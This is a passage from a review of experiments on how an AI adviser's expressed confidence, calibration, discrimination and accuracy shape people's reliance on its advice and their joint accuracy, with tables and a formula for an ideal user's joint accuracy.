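|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased people's accuracy. General hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. Hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They could still help because half of the AI's answers were wrong, and a plain "yes" or "no" probably conveyed too much confidence. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw plain answers gave correct final answers only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

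The hedges may have made people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 76% on hedged answers and 74% on plain ones, which was not a significant difference. Both are well above the 64% in the group that never saw a hedge, though the comparison is approximate because the estimates come from separate statistical models. If doubt about one answer affects how people treat the next, a study that varies confidence only between questions for the same person will miss part of the effect of confidence.

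In an exploratory analysis, hedges raised people's accuracy when the AI was wrong but lowered it when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy from 44% to 52% on wrong answers and lowered it from 92% to 89% on right ones. General hedges raised it from 33% to 48% on wrong answers and lowered it from 95% to 83% on right ones. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, hedges placed at random would probably have reduced people's accuracy overall. Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future.

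In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the main experiments, 179 people each rated 40 answers, which varied in expressed confidence (low, medium or high) and in explanation (long, short or none). More confident wording raised people's estimates for all three models. Longer explanations also raised them, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

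The versions without an explanation were the only ones that differed just in wording, for example "I am sure that the answer is A" versus "I am not sure that the answer is A". For the other versions, the model wrote a new explanation at each level of confidence, so the content changed too. In one physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the hesitant explanation included the incorrect argument that the carts might move in different directions. That argument could have lowered someone's estimate even without the hesitant wording.

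The researchers also asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability that its answer was right. From their existing data, they kept only the responses in which the wording a person had seen happened to fit that probability. In these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the estimates of people who had seen the models' ordinary explanations.

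But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across these experiments, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Better information about confidence improves decisions only if people have a better option than accepting the model's answer when confidence is low. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people could look up an answer they doubted.

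### Why do the results differ?

A difference in accuracy between the AI and the person can explain part of the disagreement. If people switched to the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it, their accuracy would change from their own level, *h*, to the AI's level, *a*. If they disagree in a share *d* of cases, the average change in accuracy per switch is therefore

$$\frac{a-h}{d}$$

The table estimates this for three of the studies, assuming that people and the AI make their errors independently.

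| Task | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Extra correct answers per 100 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 90% | 64% | +68 |
| Cities (same study) | 87% | 71% | +49 |
| Income (same study) | 78% | 70% | +21 |
| Sarcasm (same study) | 78% | 73% | +14 |
| Cities (Li and colleagues) | 70% | 65% | +10 |
| Medical questions (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 74% | −48 |

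Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the AI's confidence where switching was usually a good idea, and people's accuracy improved most on the paintings and cities. Kim and colleagues lowered the AI's confidence where following it was usually a bad idea, and people's accuracy also improved there. In simulations using the same model of human behaviour, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the benefit of exaggeration grew from 0.7 to 3.1 points as the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. They did not test this with people by varying the AI's accuracy within one task.

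This explanation does not account for the drop in accuracy that Li and colleagues found. Their overconfident AI made people switch on about two more photographs out of 30 than the matched AI did, and people ended up with 1.4 fewer correct answers. Typical switches would have improved accuracy slightly, but these extra switches were mostly to wrong advice. Perhaps people already accepted most of the correct advice when confidence averaged 70%, so higher scores mainly led them to accept advice they had been right to doubt, but the study did not test this.

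Nizri and colleagues may have found so little because of the outcome they measured. Their study and Li and colleagues' both found that miscalibration alone did not significantly change trust, but the two differ on behaviour. Li and colleagues counted switches, which rise if people become generally more willing to follow the AI. Nizri and colleagues used a correlation, which may not rise in that case. Neither team reports the other's measure, so this explanation is untested. The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* measured a different outcome, the calibration of people's own judgments.

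The size of the miscalibration is a less convincing explanation. Nizri and colleagues removed about 8 points of calibration error in the rain task, and Li and colleagues' miscalibrated AIs were off by 10 points on average. The direction of the errors could matter more. A scripted AI's scores can all be too high, but a neural network may overestimate the chance of rain on wet days and underestimate it on dry ones. Correcting those errors could leave the average forecast chance of rain almost unchanged. None of these studies compared several sizes of miscalibration or separated size from direction.

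Participants also knew different amounts about each task. In the rain task, they had no weather data, so they could only decide how to act on the model's number. In the photograph task, they had their own answer to weigh against the AI's, and higher AI confidence could change which one they chose. The loan task is closer to the photograph task because participants had information about the borrower, yet recalibration had little effect there either. Differences in knowledge are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and none of these studies varied knowledge directly.

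Feedback could help people discount misleading scores. In one condition of the dot task by Li and Steyvers, the AI's wrong answers had the higher scores, which participants could discover only from feedback. Nizri and colleagues showed the outcome after every case, but 20 outcomes are too few for someone to detect a calibration error of 9 points reliably, so learning probably does not explain the small effect of recalibration. Li and colleagues gave no feedback in their first experiment and added feedback and a warning together in their second, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. To test the role of learning, researchers would need to give people the same miscalibrated advice with and without feedback, over sessions of different lengths.

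## What have experiments found that vary both accuracy and confidence?

If calibration matters, the effect of an AI's confidence should depend on its accuracy, so testing this requires varying both. The few experiments that do so have not found this dependence in people's tendency to follow advice. They have found it in people's opinion of an adviser and in people's performance, but in the performance studies the AI's discrimination changed along with its confidence.

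### Human advisers

Psychologists first varied accuracy and confidence independently in studies of advice between people. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After making an estimate, each participant saw a fictional adviser's estimate and percentage confidence, and could then revise their own estimate. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, with a mean confidence of either 95% or 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They later rated the adviser on six qualities, including competence and reliability.

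A second experiment, with 377 people, repeated this design and added groups who received no feedback or had to pay for it. The table shows the average ratings from people who received free feedback.

| Adviser | Signed gap | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, 95% confident | −5 points | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Always right, 30% confident | −70 points | 3.67 | 4.27 |
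| Always wrong, 30% confident | +30 points | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Always wrong, 95% confident | +95 points | 2.23 | 2.39 |

High confidence slightly improved the ratings of accurate advisers (significantly only in the first experiment) and lowered those of inaccurate ones, as we would expect if people valued calibration. But accuracy mattered much more. The accurate adviser with 30% confidence was less well calibrated than the inaccurate one with the same confidence, but received much better ratings.

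Participants' behaviour did not show the interaction. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. In the first five photographs of the first experiment, people moved 85% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 50% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. People thought less of an overconfident adviser than of an equally inaccurate but unsure one, but there was no clear sign that they followed the overconfident one less.

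Without feedback, people moved 0.93 of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 0.60 of the way towards that of unsure ones. Whether the advice was right made no difference, even though wrong advice was two to four ten-pound intervals off. Confidence also made people check less. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, people with an unsure adviser bought it for an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, compared with 0.63 for people with a confident adviser.

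These advisers were extreme. No useful AI is wrong every time, and a real user would rarely get such clear evidence about its accuracy within five cases.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

In a larger experiment with AI advice, Rechkemmer and Yin (*When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, 2022) asked 1,224 people to predict whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, based on both people's backgrounds and the participant's ratings of the date. People first answered alone, then saw a model's prediction and confidence score, gave a final answer and estimated the chance that the model was right.

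The experiment had eight groups, which combined two levels of three factors:

- **Stated accuracy.** The instructions gave the model's accuracy in earlier tests as 60% or 90%.
- **Observed accuracy.** After the first 20 cases, participants learned that the model had been right in 55% or 95% of them.
- **Confidence.** The model's scores were all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%.

In the second half, everyone judged the same 20 cases and saw the same recommendations, 16 of which were correct. The groups differed in the model's confidence and in its reputation for accuracy. The table shows, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), how much each factor changed four measures of trust in these cases.

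| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the model is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Confidence changed how likely people said a prediction was to be right, but had almost no effect on whether they followed it. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on switching runs from −0.08 to 0.15. This excludes an effect as large as the one in Li and colleagues' experiment, where overconfidence raised switching by 0.6 standard deviations.

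In the first 20 cases, before participants learned the model's results, the effect of confidence on switching was also small, at 0.15 standard deviations with the less accurate models and 0.06 with the more accurate ones. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. Stated accuracy had a clearer effect in those cases (0.17 and 0.30).

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate, so confidence matters less when both are available. This could explain why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose participants had no information about accuracy. It also fits Sah and colleagues' finding that participants relied on confidence mainly when they had no feedback.

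The larger effect on estimated chances may come partly from how the researchers asked for the estimates. The model's score and the participant's estimate were both numbers from 0 to 1 for the same event, so people may have started from the score and adjusted it. People may also switch only when they think the model is likely enough to be right, in which case a higher score could raise their estimate without making them switch.

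Another explanation is that each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, and had nothing to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues showed each person a wide range of scores and found more switching when the score was above 80%. Fregosi and colleagues varied confidence from one puzzle to the next, and people found the advice more useful when confidence was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). But in the study by Li and colleagues, each person also used an AI with only one general level of confidence, and that level still strongly affected switching, so the information about accuracy is the more likely reason for the difference.

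#### Was there an interaction?

Rechkemmer and Yin found no significant interaction between confidence and observed accuracy on any of the four measures (*p* = 0.71 for switching). People did not follow the model noticeably more when its confidence matched the accuracy they had observed. Confidence interacted only with stated accuracy. A high confidence score raised people's estimates more when the instructions described the model as 90% accurate. The confidence interval for that interaction extended about 0.23 standard deviations in each direction, so the experiment could have missed similarly small effects on switching.

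Miscalibration could still be harmful even without an interaction in switching, because the value of a switch depends on the AI's accuracy. In the first 20 cases, people working alone were right 54% of the time. If their errors were independent of the model's, 100 extra switches would have produced about 89 more correct answers with the 95% accurate model, but only about 3 with the 55% accurate one. The four measures did not include joint accuracy, which would show this difference.

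The effect of observed accuracy also shows that a short trial can mislead people. In the second half, all the models were 80% accurate and people alone were 63% accurate. If the models' errors were independent of people's, the model was right in about 70% of disagreements. People who had seen it score 55% earlier switched less often, so they probably rejected a lot of correct advice.

The comparison between levels of stated accuracy is clean because both groups saw the same predictions and scores from the same model. The other comparisons are less clean because the researchers used four real models, one for each combination of confidence and observed accuracy, and these also differed in discrimination. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.64 for the neural network and between 0.18 and 0.28 for the other three. This difference could have hidden or created an interaction,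 although the effect of confidence was so small that there is little to explain.

### Flagging uncertain images

In a 2024 experiment that studied performance more directly, the US Air Force Research Laboratory had 23 people each supervise four image classifiers, which could recognise only cats and dogs. In every round, participants saw 15 pictures of cats, dogs and other small mammals, each with the classifier's label below it, and had 18 seconds to correct any wrong labels. A picture's border was green if the classifier was at least 80% confident and yellow if it was less confident. Participants worked with each classifier for five rounds and lost 25 cents of their bonus for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

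The classifiers had either 1 or 5 wrong labels per round (93% or 67% accuracy), and either 1 or 5 yellow borders. The table shows what each combination meant for someone looking for errors, assuming that correct labels got yellow borders only once every wrong label had one.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Yellow borders | Wrong labels with a green border | Correct labels with a yellow border | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
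| 93% | High | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 93% | Low | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 67% | High | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 67% | Low | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Accuracy and confidence interacted significantly (*F* = 9.05, *p* = 0.004). Performance was significantly worse with the inaccurate but confident classifier than with any of the other three. With the accurate classifiers, the number of yellow borders made no significant difference, so four needless warnings did little harm. People also took longest to correct errors with the inaccurate but confident classifier, though not significantly longer than with the other inaccurate classifier.

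Harm from overconfidence and poor discrimination could explain this result equally well. The inaccurate but confident classifier gave green borders to all 10 correct labels and to 4 of the 5 wrong ones, and the fifth had a yellow border. Of the 50 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong label, the correct one had the higher confidence in 10 and the two tied in 40. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (10 + 20) / 50, or 0.60, compared with 1.00 for the equally inaccurate classifier with five yellow borders. If the single yellow border had been on a correct label instead, the AUC would have been 0.45.

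With three of the classifiers, someone who checked only the yellow pictures would have found every error. With the remaining classifier, they would have found one of the five errors and would have had to search 14 green pictures for the other four. The classifiers made 0, 0, 4 and 0 errors without a warning, and these counts are enough to predict the interaction without considering calibration.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing numerical scores and raising them all by the same amount. For example, wrong labels might have scores of 35% and correct ones 55% in one version, and 75% and 95% in another. Mean confidence would rise by 40 points, while the AUC would be 1 in both versions. Because the borders had only two colours, the experimenters could not raise the classifier's displayed confidence without removing some warnings.

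The result for needless warnings is also weaker evidence about underconfidence than it seems. Yellow meant confidence below 80%, and the accurate classifier with five yellow borders was correct on 4 of those 5 labels (80%), barely outside that range. The inaccurate but confident classifier was more clearly miscalibrated. Green meant confidence of at least 80%, but only 10 of its 14 green labels (71%) were correct.

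The sample was small, but each person worked with all four classifiers, so differences in ability between people could not produce the result. A scoring mistake is a greater concern. In one round with the inaccurate but confident classifier, the program treated two wrong labels as correct and penalised people who changed them. This could have lowered that classifier's average score by up to 0.4 pictures per round. Even two pictures matter because people left only about 11 of 300 wrong, judging by their average bonus of $17.35 out of $20.

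A follow-up makes it less likely that this mistake explains the result. In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) again had each participant work with classifiers of varying accuracy and confidence, and the effect of accuracy again depended on confidence. In most comparisons, people performed worse and took longer with inaccurate but confident classifiers, trusted them less, and considered them less trustworthy. Confident but inaccurate human advisers received similarly poor ratings.

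A simpler laboratory comparison has the same problem of interpretation. Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gave 130 people either a calibrated classifier or one that was highly confident regardless of its accuracy. If all the second classifier's labels have the same high-confidence border, the borders cannot help anyone find an error (AUC = 0.5). An advantage for the calibrated classifier could therefore come from its warnings of likely errors, its lower overall confidence or both.

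#### Errors that are easier to understand

Two AIs can also have the same accuracy and pattern of confidence but make different kinds of error. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested this with 130 people and the same image task. Every classifier mislabelled 5 of 15 pictures and put a yellow border on all five, so accuracy was 67% and AUC was 1 in both groups. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, which the classifier had learned to recognise, while the other saw errors on animals outside its training, such as squirrels.

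People corrected an average of 4.57 of the 5 errors on cats and dogs, and 4.25 of the errors on other animals. They took slightly longer over the cats and dogs (9.6 seconds against 9.1). Those who saw errors on other animals felt they understood better how the classifier worked, but did not rate its performance significantly higher or report a greater willingness to rely on it. The researchers suggest that understandable errors may have made people complacent, but warn that the difference in people's performance was small and could be due to chance.

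The experiment with four classifiers kept the mix of animals among the errors constant, so error type does not explain its results. But error type could easily confound a comparison of two real classifiers. For example, if the more accurate one has learned to recognise squirrels, it will make different kinds of errors as well as fewer of them.

Some participants checked every picture, including the green ones, despite the yellow borders' perfect record, because the classifier made too many mistakes to seem trustworthy. One participant wrote that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Low accuracy can therefore make people neglect confidence information that would save them work, at least over five rounds.

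### Trading accuracy for discrimination

If discrimination explains the Air Force results, people should perform better with a more discriminating AI even when its accuracy stays the same. Li and Steyvers tested this in their 2025 experiment with coloured dots. They randomly assigned 110 people to one of five AIs, with 21 to 23 people per AI. Participants chose the most common colour, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer and confidence rating. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

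Four of the AIs were 66% accurate but differed in AUC. The fifth was 55% accurate, about the same as people working alone, but had an AUC of 0.99.

| AI | Accuracy | AUC | People's accuracy alone | Joint accuracy | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 10 points |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 14 points |
| C | 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 20 points |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 25 points |
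| E | 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 21 points |

Among the four AIs with equal accuracy, joint accuracy rose with AUC (*p* < 0.001). In a regression, the difference in AUC between A and D slightly more than doubled the odds of a correct final answer. People with AI A did about as well as if they had copied all its answers. People with AI D did 12 points better than the AI alone, so they must have used its scores to decide when to keep their own answers.

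The results for AI E show that discrimination can matter more than accuracy. E was 11 percentage points less accurate than A, B and C, but people did significantly better with E than with any of the other three. The odds of a correct final answer with A, B and C were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with E, respectively. Alone, neither E nor its users were right much more than half the time, but together they were right 78% of the time.

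A developer choosing between these AIs on accuracy alone would pick the wrong one. The example favours discrimination, however, because its AUC of 0.99 is much higher than the 0.50 to 0.81 that Cacioli found in language models on exam questions.

#### Did calibration change as well?

Calibration may have changed along with AUC, but we can't tell from the published results because Li and Steyvers report neither the mean confidence nor the calibration error of each AI. In the signal-detection model that generated the scores, calibration requires the standard deviation *σ* of the log-odds to equal the separation *d* between correct and wrong answers. The AUCs of the four AIs with equal accuracy correspond to *d* values of 0, 1, 1.73 and 3.29.

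For each of the three possibilities in the table, the midpoint of the two score distributions fits the AI's accuracy of 66%, so only the spread can cause miscalibration.

| Spread of the scores | Calibration error as AUC rises from A to D |
|---|---|
| *σ* = *d* for each AI | Zero throughout |
| *σ* = 1 for every AI | 0.16, 0, 0.08, 0.13 |
| *σ* = 3.29 for every AI | Falls from about 0.34 to zero |

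In the first case, calibration cannot explain the rise in joint accuracy. In the second, it is a poor explanation, because people did better with D than with B even though D was less calibrated. In the third, calibration improves along with AUC, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

AI A, with an AUC of 0.50, could be calibrated only if it gave every answer the same score, 66%. If its scores varied, they were miscalibrated as well as uninformative, because an answer with 90% confidence was no more likely to be right than one with 40%.

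The confidence scale was also ambiguous, because a pure guess counted as 0 but would be right 25% of the time with four colours. Participants could reasonably read a score of 50 as a 50% chance of being right, or as halfway between 25% and 100%, which is 62.5%, so an AI calibrated on one reading would be miscalibrated on the other. Participants could learn what the scores meant from the feedback, so either kind of miscalibration probably mattered less than it would for a new user.

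#### The missing combinations

The experiment had only one AI with 55% accuracy, so it was not a full factorial design. E differs from A, B and C in both accuracy and AUC. Comparing them shows that a particular gain in discrimination can compensate for a particular loss of accuracy, but not how much each property contributes.

D and E are the only pair that differ in accuracy but have the same AUC. Their joint accuracy was equal, but the researchers did not include D in their statistical comparison with E. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −5 to +5 points. A user who always knew when the AI was right, and otherwise relied on their own answer, would do only about 3 points better with D, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that size. D's users were less accurate than E's before seeing the advice but gained more from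 it (25 points against 21), which is weak evidence that D's extra accuracy may have helped.

The most important missing combination is an AI with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.50. If people's joint accuracy with it were 67%, the same as with A, AI accuracy would seem not to matter at either level of discrimination. If it were 57%, an 11-point increase in AI accuracy would raise joint accuracy by 10 points when the confidence scores were uninformative, but not at all when they were almost perfect. Both possibilities are compatible with the results for the five AIs that Li and Steyvers tested. In the second case, a developer could make the model more accurate as a good substitute for improving its confidence scores, but this would add little once the scores were good.

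## Would a fully informed user be harmed by miscalibration?

A user who knows how often the AI is right at each displayed score loses nothing if all the scores are too high or too low, because they can correct for it. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, calibration may have changed along with discrimination, but the calibration would not have mattered to participants who had worked out what the scores meant.

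### Undoing a distortion

The example AI is right on 60% of the recommendations in its weaker half and 80% of those in its stronger half. Suppose a person has a 65% chance of being right on each question. The person does best by keeping their own answers on the weaker half and following the AI on the stronger half, which gives a joint accuracy of 72.5%. The table shows what happens when the recommendations stay the same but the scores change.

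| Scores on the weaker and stronger half | Joint accuracy if the person takes scores at face value | Joint accuracy if the person knows how often each score is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 70% and 90% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 80% and 60% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 70% |

A person who takes the raised scores at face value follows the AI on the weaker half too, because 70% is higher than their own 65%. An informed person knows that 70% means 60% and makes the same decisions as before. They can even use the swapped scores, by trusting the AI more when its score is lower. But when every recommendation has the same score, a person can't tell which half a recommendation belongs to, however much they know about the AI. Even for someone who takes the scores at face value, miscalibration matters only if it moves a score past their own confidence.

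The same reasoning applies to people's own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that blood cells were cancerous, first without an AI, then with one, then without it again. Only the 100 people who had seen the classifier's original, underconfident probabilities became better calibrated; their average reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. But after the researchers recalibrated everyone's judgments to remove any general tendency to be too extreme or too cautious, this group's judgments were no more informative than those of the other groups. The group had learned to be less certain overall, but not to tell which cells they should be more certain about. A colleague who already knew how to interpret their judgments would therefore have gained almost nothing from the change.

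The argument covers only the decision at hand, but in that experiment the AI's miscalibration also changed how people judged later cells on their own, and in this case it helped them.

### What does joint accuracy depend on?

Li and Steyvers derived a formula for the joint accuracy of an ideal user. Let *h* be the user's own chance of being right, which is the same on every question. As in their simulated AI, *θ* is the AI's accuracy, *d* measures its discrimination and *L* converts a probability into log-odds. The formula is

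$$\text{joint accuracy} = h\,\big[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\big] + \theta\,\big[1-\Phi(r)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad r = \frac{L(h)-L(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The ideal user follows the AI whenever its score is above a switch point, the score at which the AI and the user are equally likely to be right. The number *r* is the position of the switch point, measured in standard deviations from the average score of the correct recommendations.

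| Term | Meaning | Example, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta\,\Phi(r)$ | Correct recommendations that the user rejects | 11.1 |
| $(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)$ | Wrong recommendations that the user rejects | 17.5 |
| $\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]$ | Correct recommendations that the user accepts | 54.9 |

This example uses AI B from the dot experiment (66% accuracy, an AUC of 0.76 and so a *d* of 1) and a user who is right 55% of the time. The user rejects 28.6 recommendations and gets 15.7 (55%) of those questions right. With the 54.9 correct recommendations the user accepts, the total is 70.6 correct answers.

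The general level of the scores does not appear in the formula, and neither does their spread except through *d*. Both affect only the switch point *s*, which satisfies

$$L(s) = \frac{\sigma^2\,[L(h)-L(\theta)]}{\mu_1-\mu_0} + \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

For a calibrated AI, the switch point is the user's own confidence, here 55%. If a developer doubles the odds expressed by every score, a score of 55% becomes 71%. The switch point also moves to 71%, so the user accepts the same recommendations as before.

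### How close did people come to the ideal?

The table compares the formula's results with what participants achieved. The formula is applied to a user who is right 55% of the time, the average for people working alone in the experiment.

| AI | Accuracy | AUC | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
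| C | 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| E | 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The predictions are close, and the formula correctly places E above A, B and C. However, people benefited less from discrimination than an ideal user would. From A to D, joint accuracy rose by 11 points instead of the predicted 16. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points, so chance could explain part of the gap for any single AI, but the shortfall grows steadily from B to D.

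Differences between the groups explain the result for E but not the one for D. E's users were right 57% of the time before they saw the advice, which raises the accuracy predicted for them to 78%, the same as they achieved. D's users were right only 53% of the time before seeing the advice, but the accuracy predicted for them is still 82%.

The comparison may make the participants look better than they were, because real people are more sure of some answers than others. Suppose someone is right on 80% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other half, and knows which half is which. Their average is still 55%, but with AI A they could reach 73% by keeping the answers they were sure of. With D they could reach 83%, barely more than the 82% in the table, because D's scores already show when to reject its advice. Li and Steyvers have a second formula for users whose confidence varies. It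 depends on the average and spread of the user's confidence as well as on *θ* and *d*, but it also doesn't depend on the level of the AI's scores.

These results support the part of the theory about discrimination. They do not test whether changing the level of the scores is harmless, because no two groups saw the same AI with differently scaled scores.

### When does a less accurate AI help more?

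A less accurate AI can be more useful if it shows the user which of its answers to reject and the user has better answers to replace them with. The table gives the formula's results for three of the AIs and three users.

| User's accuracy alone | With A (66%, AUC 0.50) | With C (66%, AUC 0.89) | With E (55%, AUC 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four colours) | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| 55% | 66% | 76% | 77% |
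| 80% | 80% | 86% | 89% |

For someone who can only guess, E is the worst of the three. The person can spot almost all of its errors from its scores but can rarely correct them. Li and Steyvers note that a user who knows nothing should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters. As users become more accurate, E becomes more useful than the other two. For the user who is 55% accurate, an AI that is 66% accurate would need an AUC of about 0.92 to be as useful as E.

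The reversal can occur without near-perfect discrimination. For the same user, an AI with 60% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80 gives a joint accuracy of 69%, while one with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.65 gives 67%. Both AUCs are within the range that Cacioli found in current language models.

### What if the errors overlap?

The formula assumes that the user knows how often the AI is right at each score and how likely their own answers are to be right. It also assumes that the user's errors are independent of the AI's. The dot task guaranteed this, but the questions on which a real AI has low confidence are often hard for people as well.

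Suppose the user of AI B is right on only 45% of the 28.6 questions where they reject its advice, and on 59% of the others. Their overall accuracy without the AI is still 55%, but joint accuracy falls from 71% to 68%. An informed user who knew about the overlap would lower their switch point and recover a little of the loss.

Overlap between the evidence a person and a model use also affects whether calibrated scores are the best ones to use. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied a program that uses Bayes' rule to combine a model's probabilities with a person's answer. The program assumes that, once the correct answer is known, the person's response tells us nothing more about the model's. If the person and the model rely on the same evidence, the program counts it twice.

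For example, suppose a model has extracted everything useful from an image and gives one of two options an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1). A person who is right 80% of the time looks at the same image and chooses the same option. The program multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, although the true chance is still 80%. If the model were underconfident and gave 67% (2 to 1), the program would get 89%, which is closer to the truth.

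To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues used temperature scaling to vary the calibration of an image classifier, then combined each version's predictions with people's answers about noisy photographs. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions. In a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, they replaced the person with another model. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combined predictions when that model was given only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. When the second model was a copy of the classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combined predictions.

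In these tests, a program combined the probabilities, taking them at face value. A fully informed user would know how much the errors overlap, and so would not need a distorted score to compensate. But recalibrating the AI could worsen the decisions of a user who ignores the overlap.

### Should scores match the user's own confidence?

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) raises a different objection to calibration as a target. Calibration averages over all levels of the user's own confidence, but the best decision depends on both that confidence and the AI's score.

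Their theory covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a card is red. The AI's score *c* and the person's confidence *h* are now both probabilities of the same outcome, here "red". The AI is aligned with the person if

$$P(\text{red} \mid c, h) \le P(\text{red} \mid c', h') \quad \text{whenever } c \le c' \text{ and } h \le h'$$

The chance of red must not fall when the AI or the person becomes more confident in red and neither becomes less confident. The maximum alignment error is the largest fall that breaks this rule.

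The following invented example has 100 cards. The AI is calibrated but not aligned with the person.

| AI's score for red | Person's confidence in red | Cards | Red cards | Share red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 60% | Low | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 60% | High | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | High | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Of the 40 cards with a score of 60%, 24 are red, so the AI is calibrated at that score, as it is at the other two. The person's confidence is also informative overall, since 65% of the high-confidence cards are red and only 40% of the low-confidence ones are. But among the cards with a score of 60%, the high-confidence cards are red less often than the low-confidence ones, and the alignment error is 40 points.

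The best policy is to guess black on the third row and red on the second, which gets 78 cards right in total. Few people would discover it, because it means guessing red when they doubt it and black when they are fairly sure of red. For Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, a rational user never becomes less inclined to guess red when both confidences rise. Such a user can get at most 74 cards right, the same number as by always following the AI.

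Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many cases like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but no rational user can make the best decisions. They also prove that alignment is enough to avoid the problem. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an alignment error of *α* lowers the best rational user's accuracy by at most 2.5*α*.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would replace its score of 60% with 80% when the person's confidence was low and with 40% when it was high. A person who guessed red above 50% would then get all 78 right. The person would first have to tell the system how confident they were.

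This objection does not show that ordinary overconfidence is any more harmful to an informed user. Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so if the AI in the example showed 30%, 70% and 100%, it would be less calibrated but exactly as aligned. Misalignment hurts only users who don't know how often cards are red for every combination of the two confidences, or who won't act against their own judgment.

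### A card game with adjustable alignment

The 2023 paper compared alignment across four tasks, using data collected by Vodrahalli and colleagues. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the paper called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from it. They first gave their confidence that the card was red, then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess.

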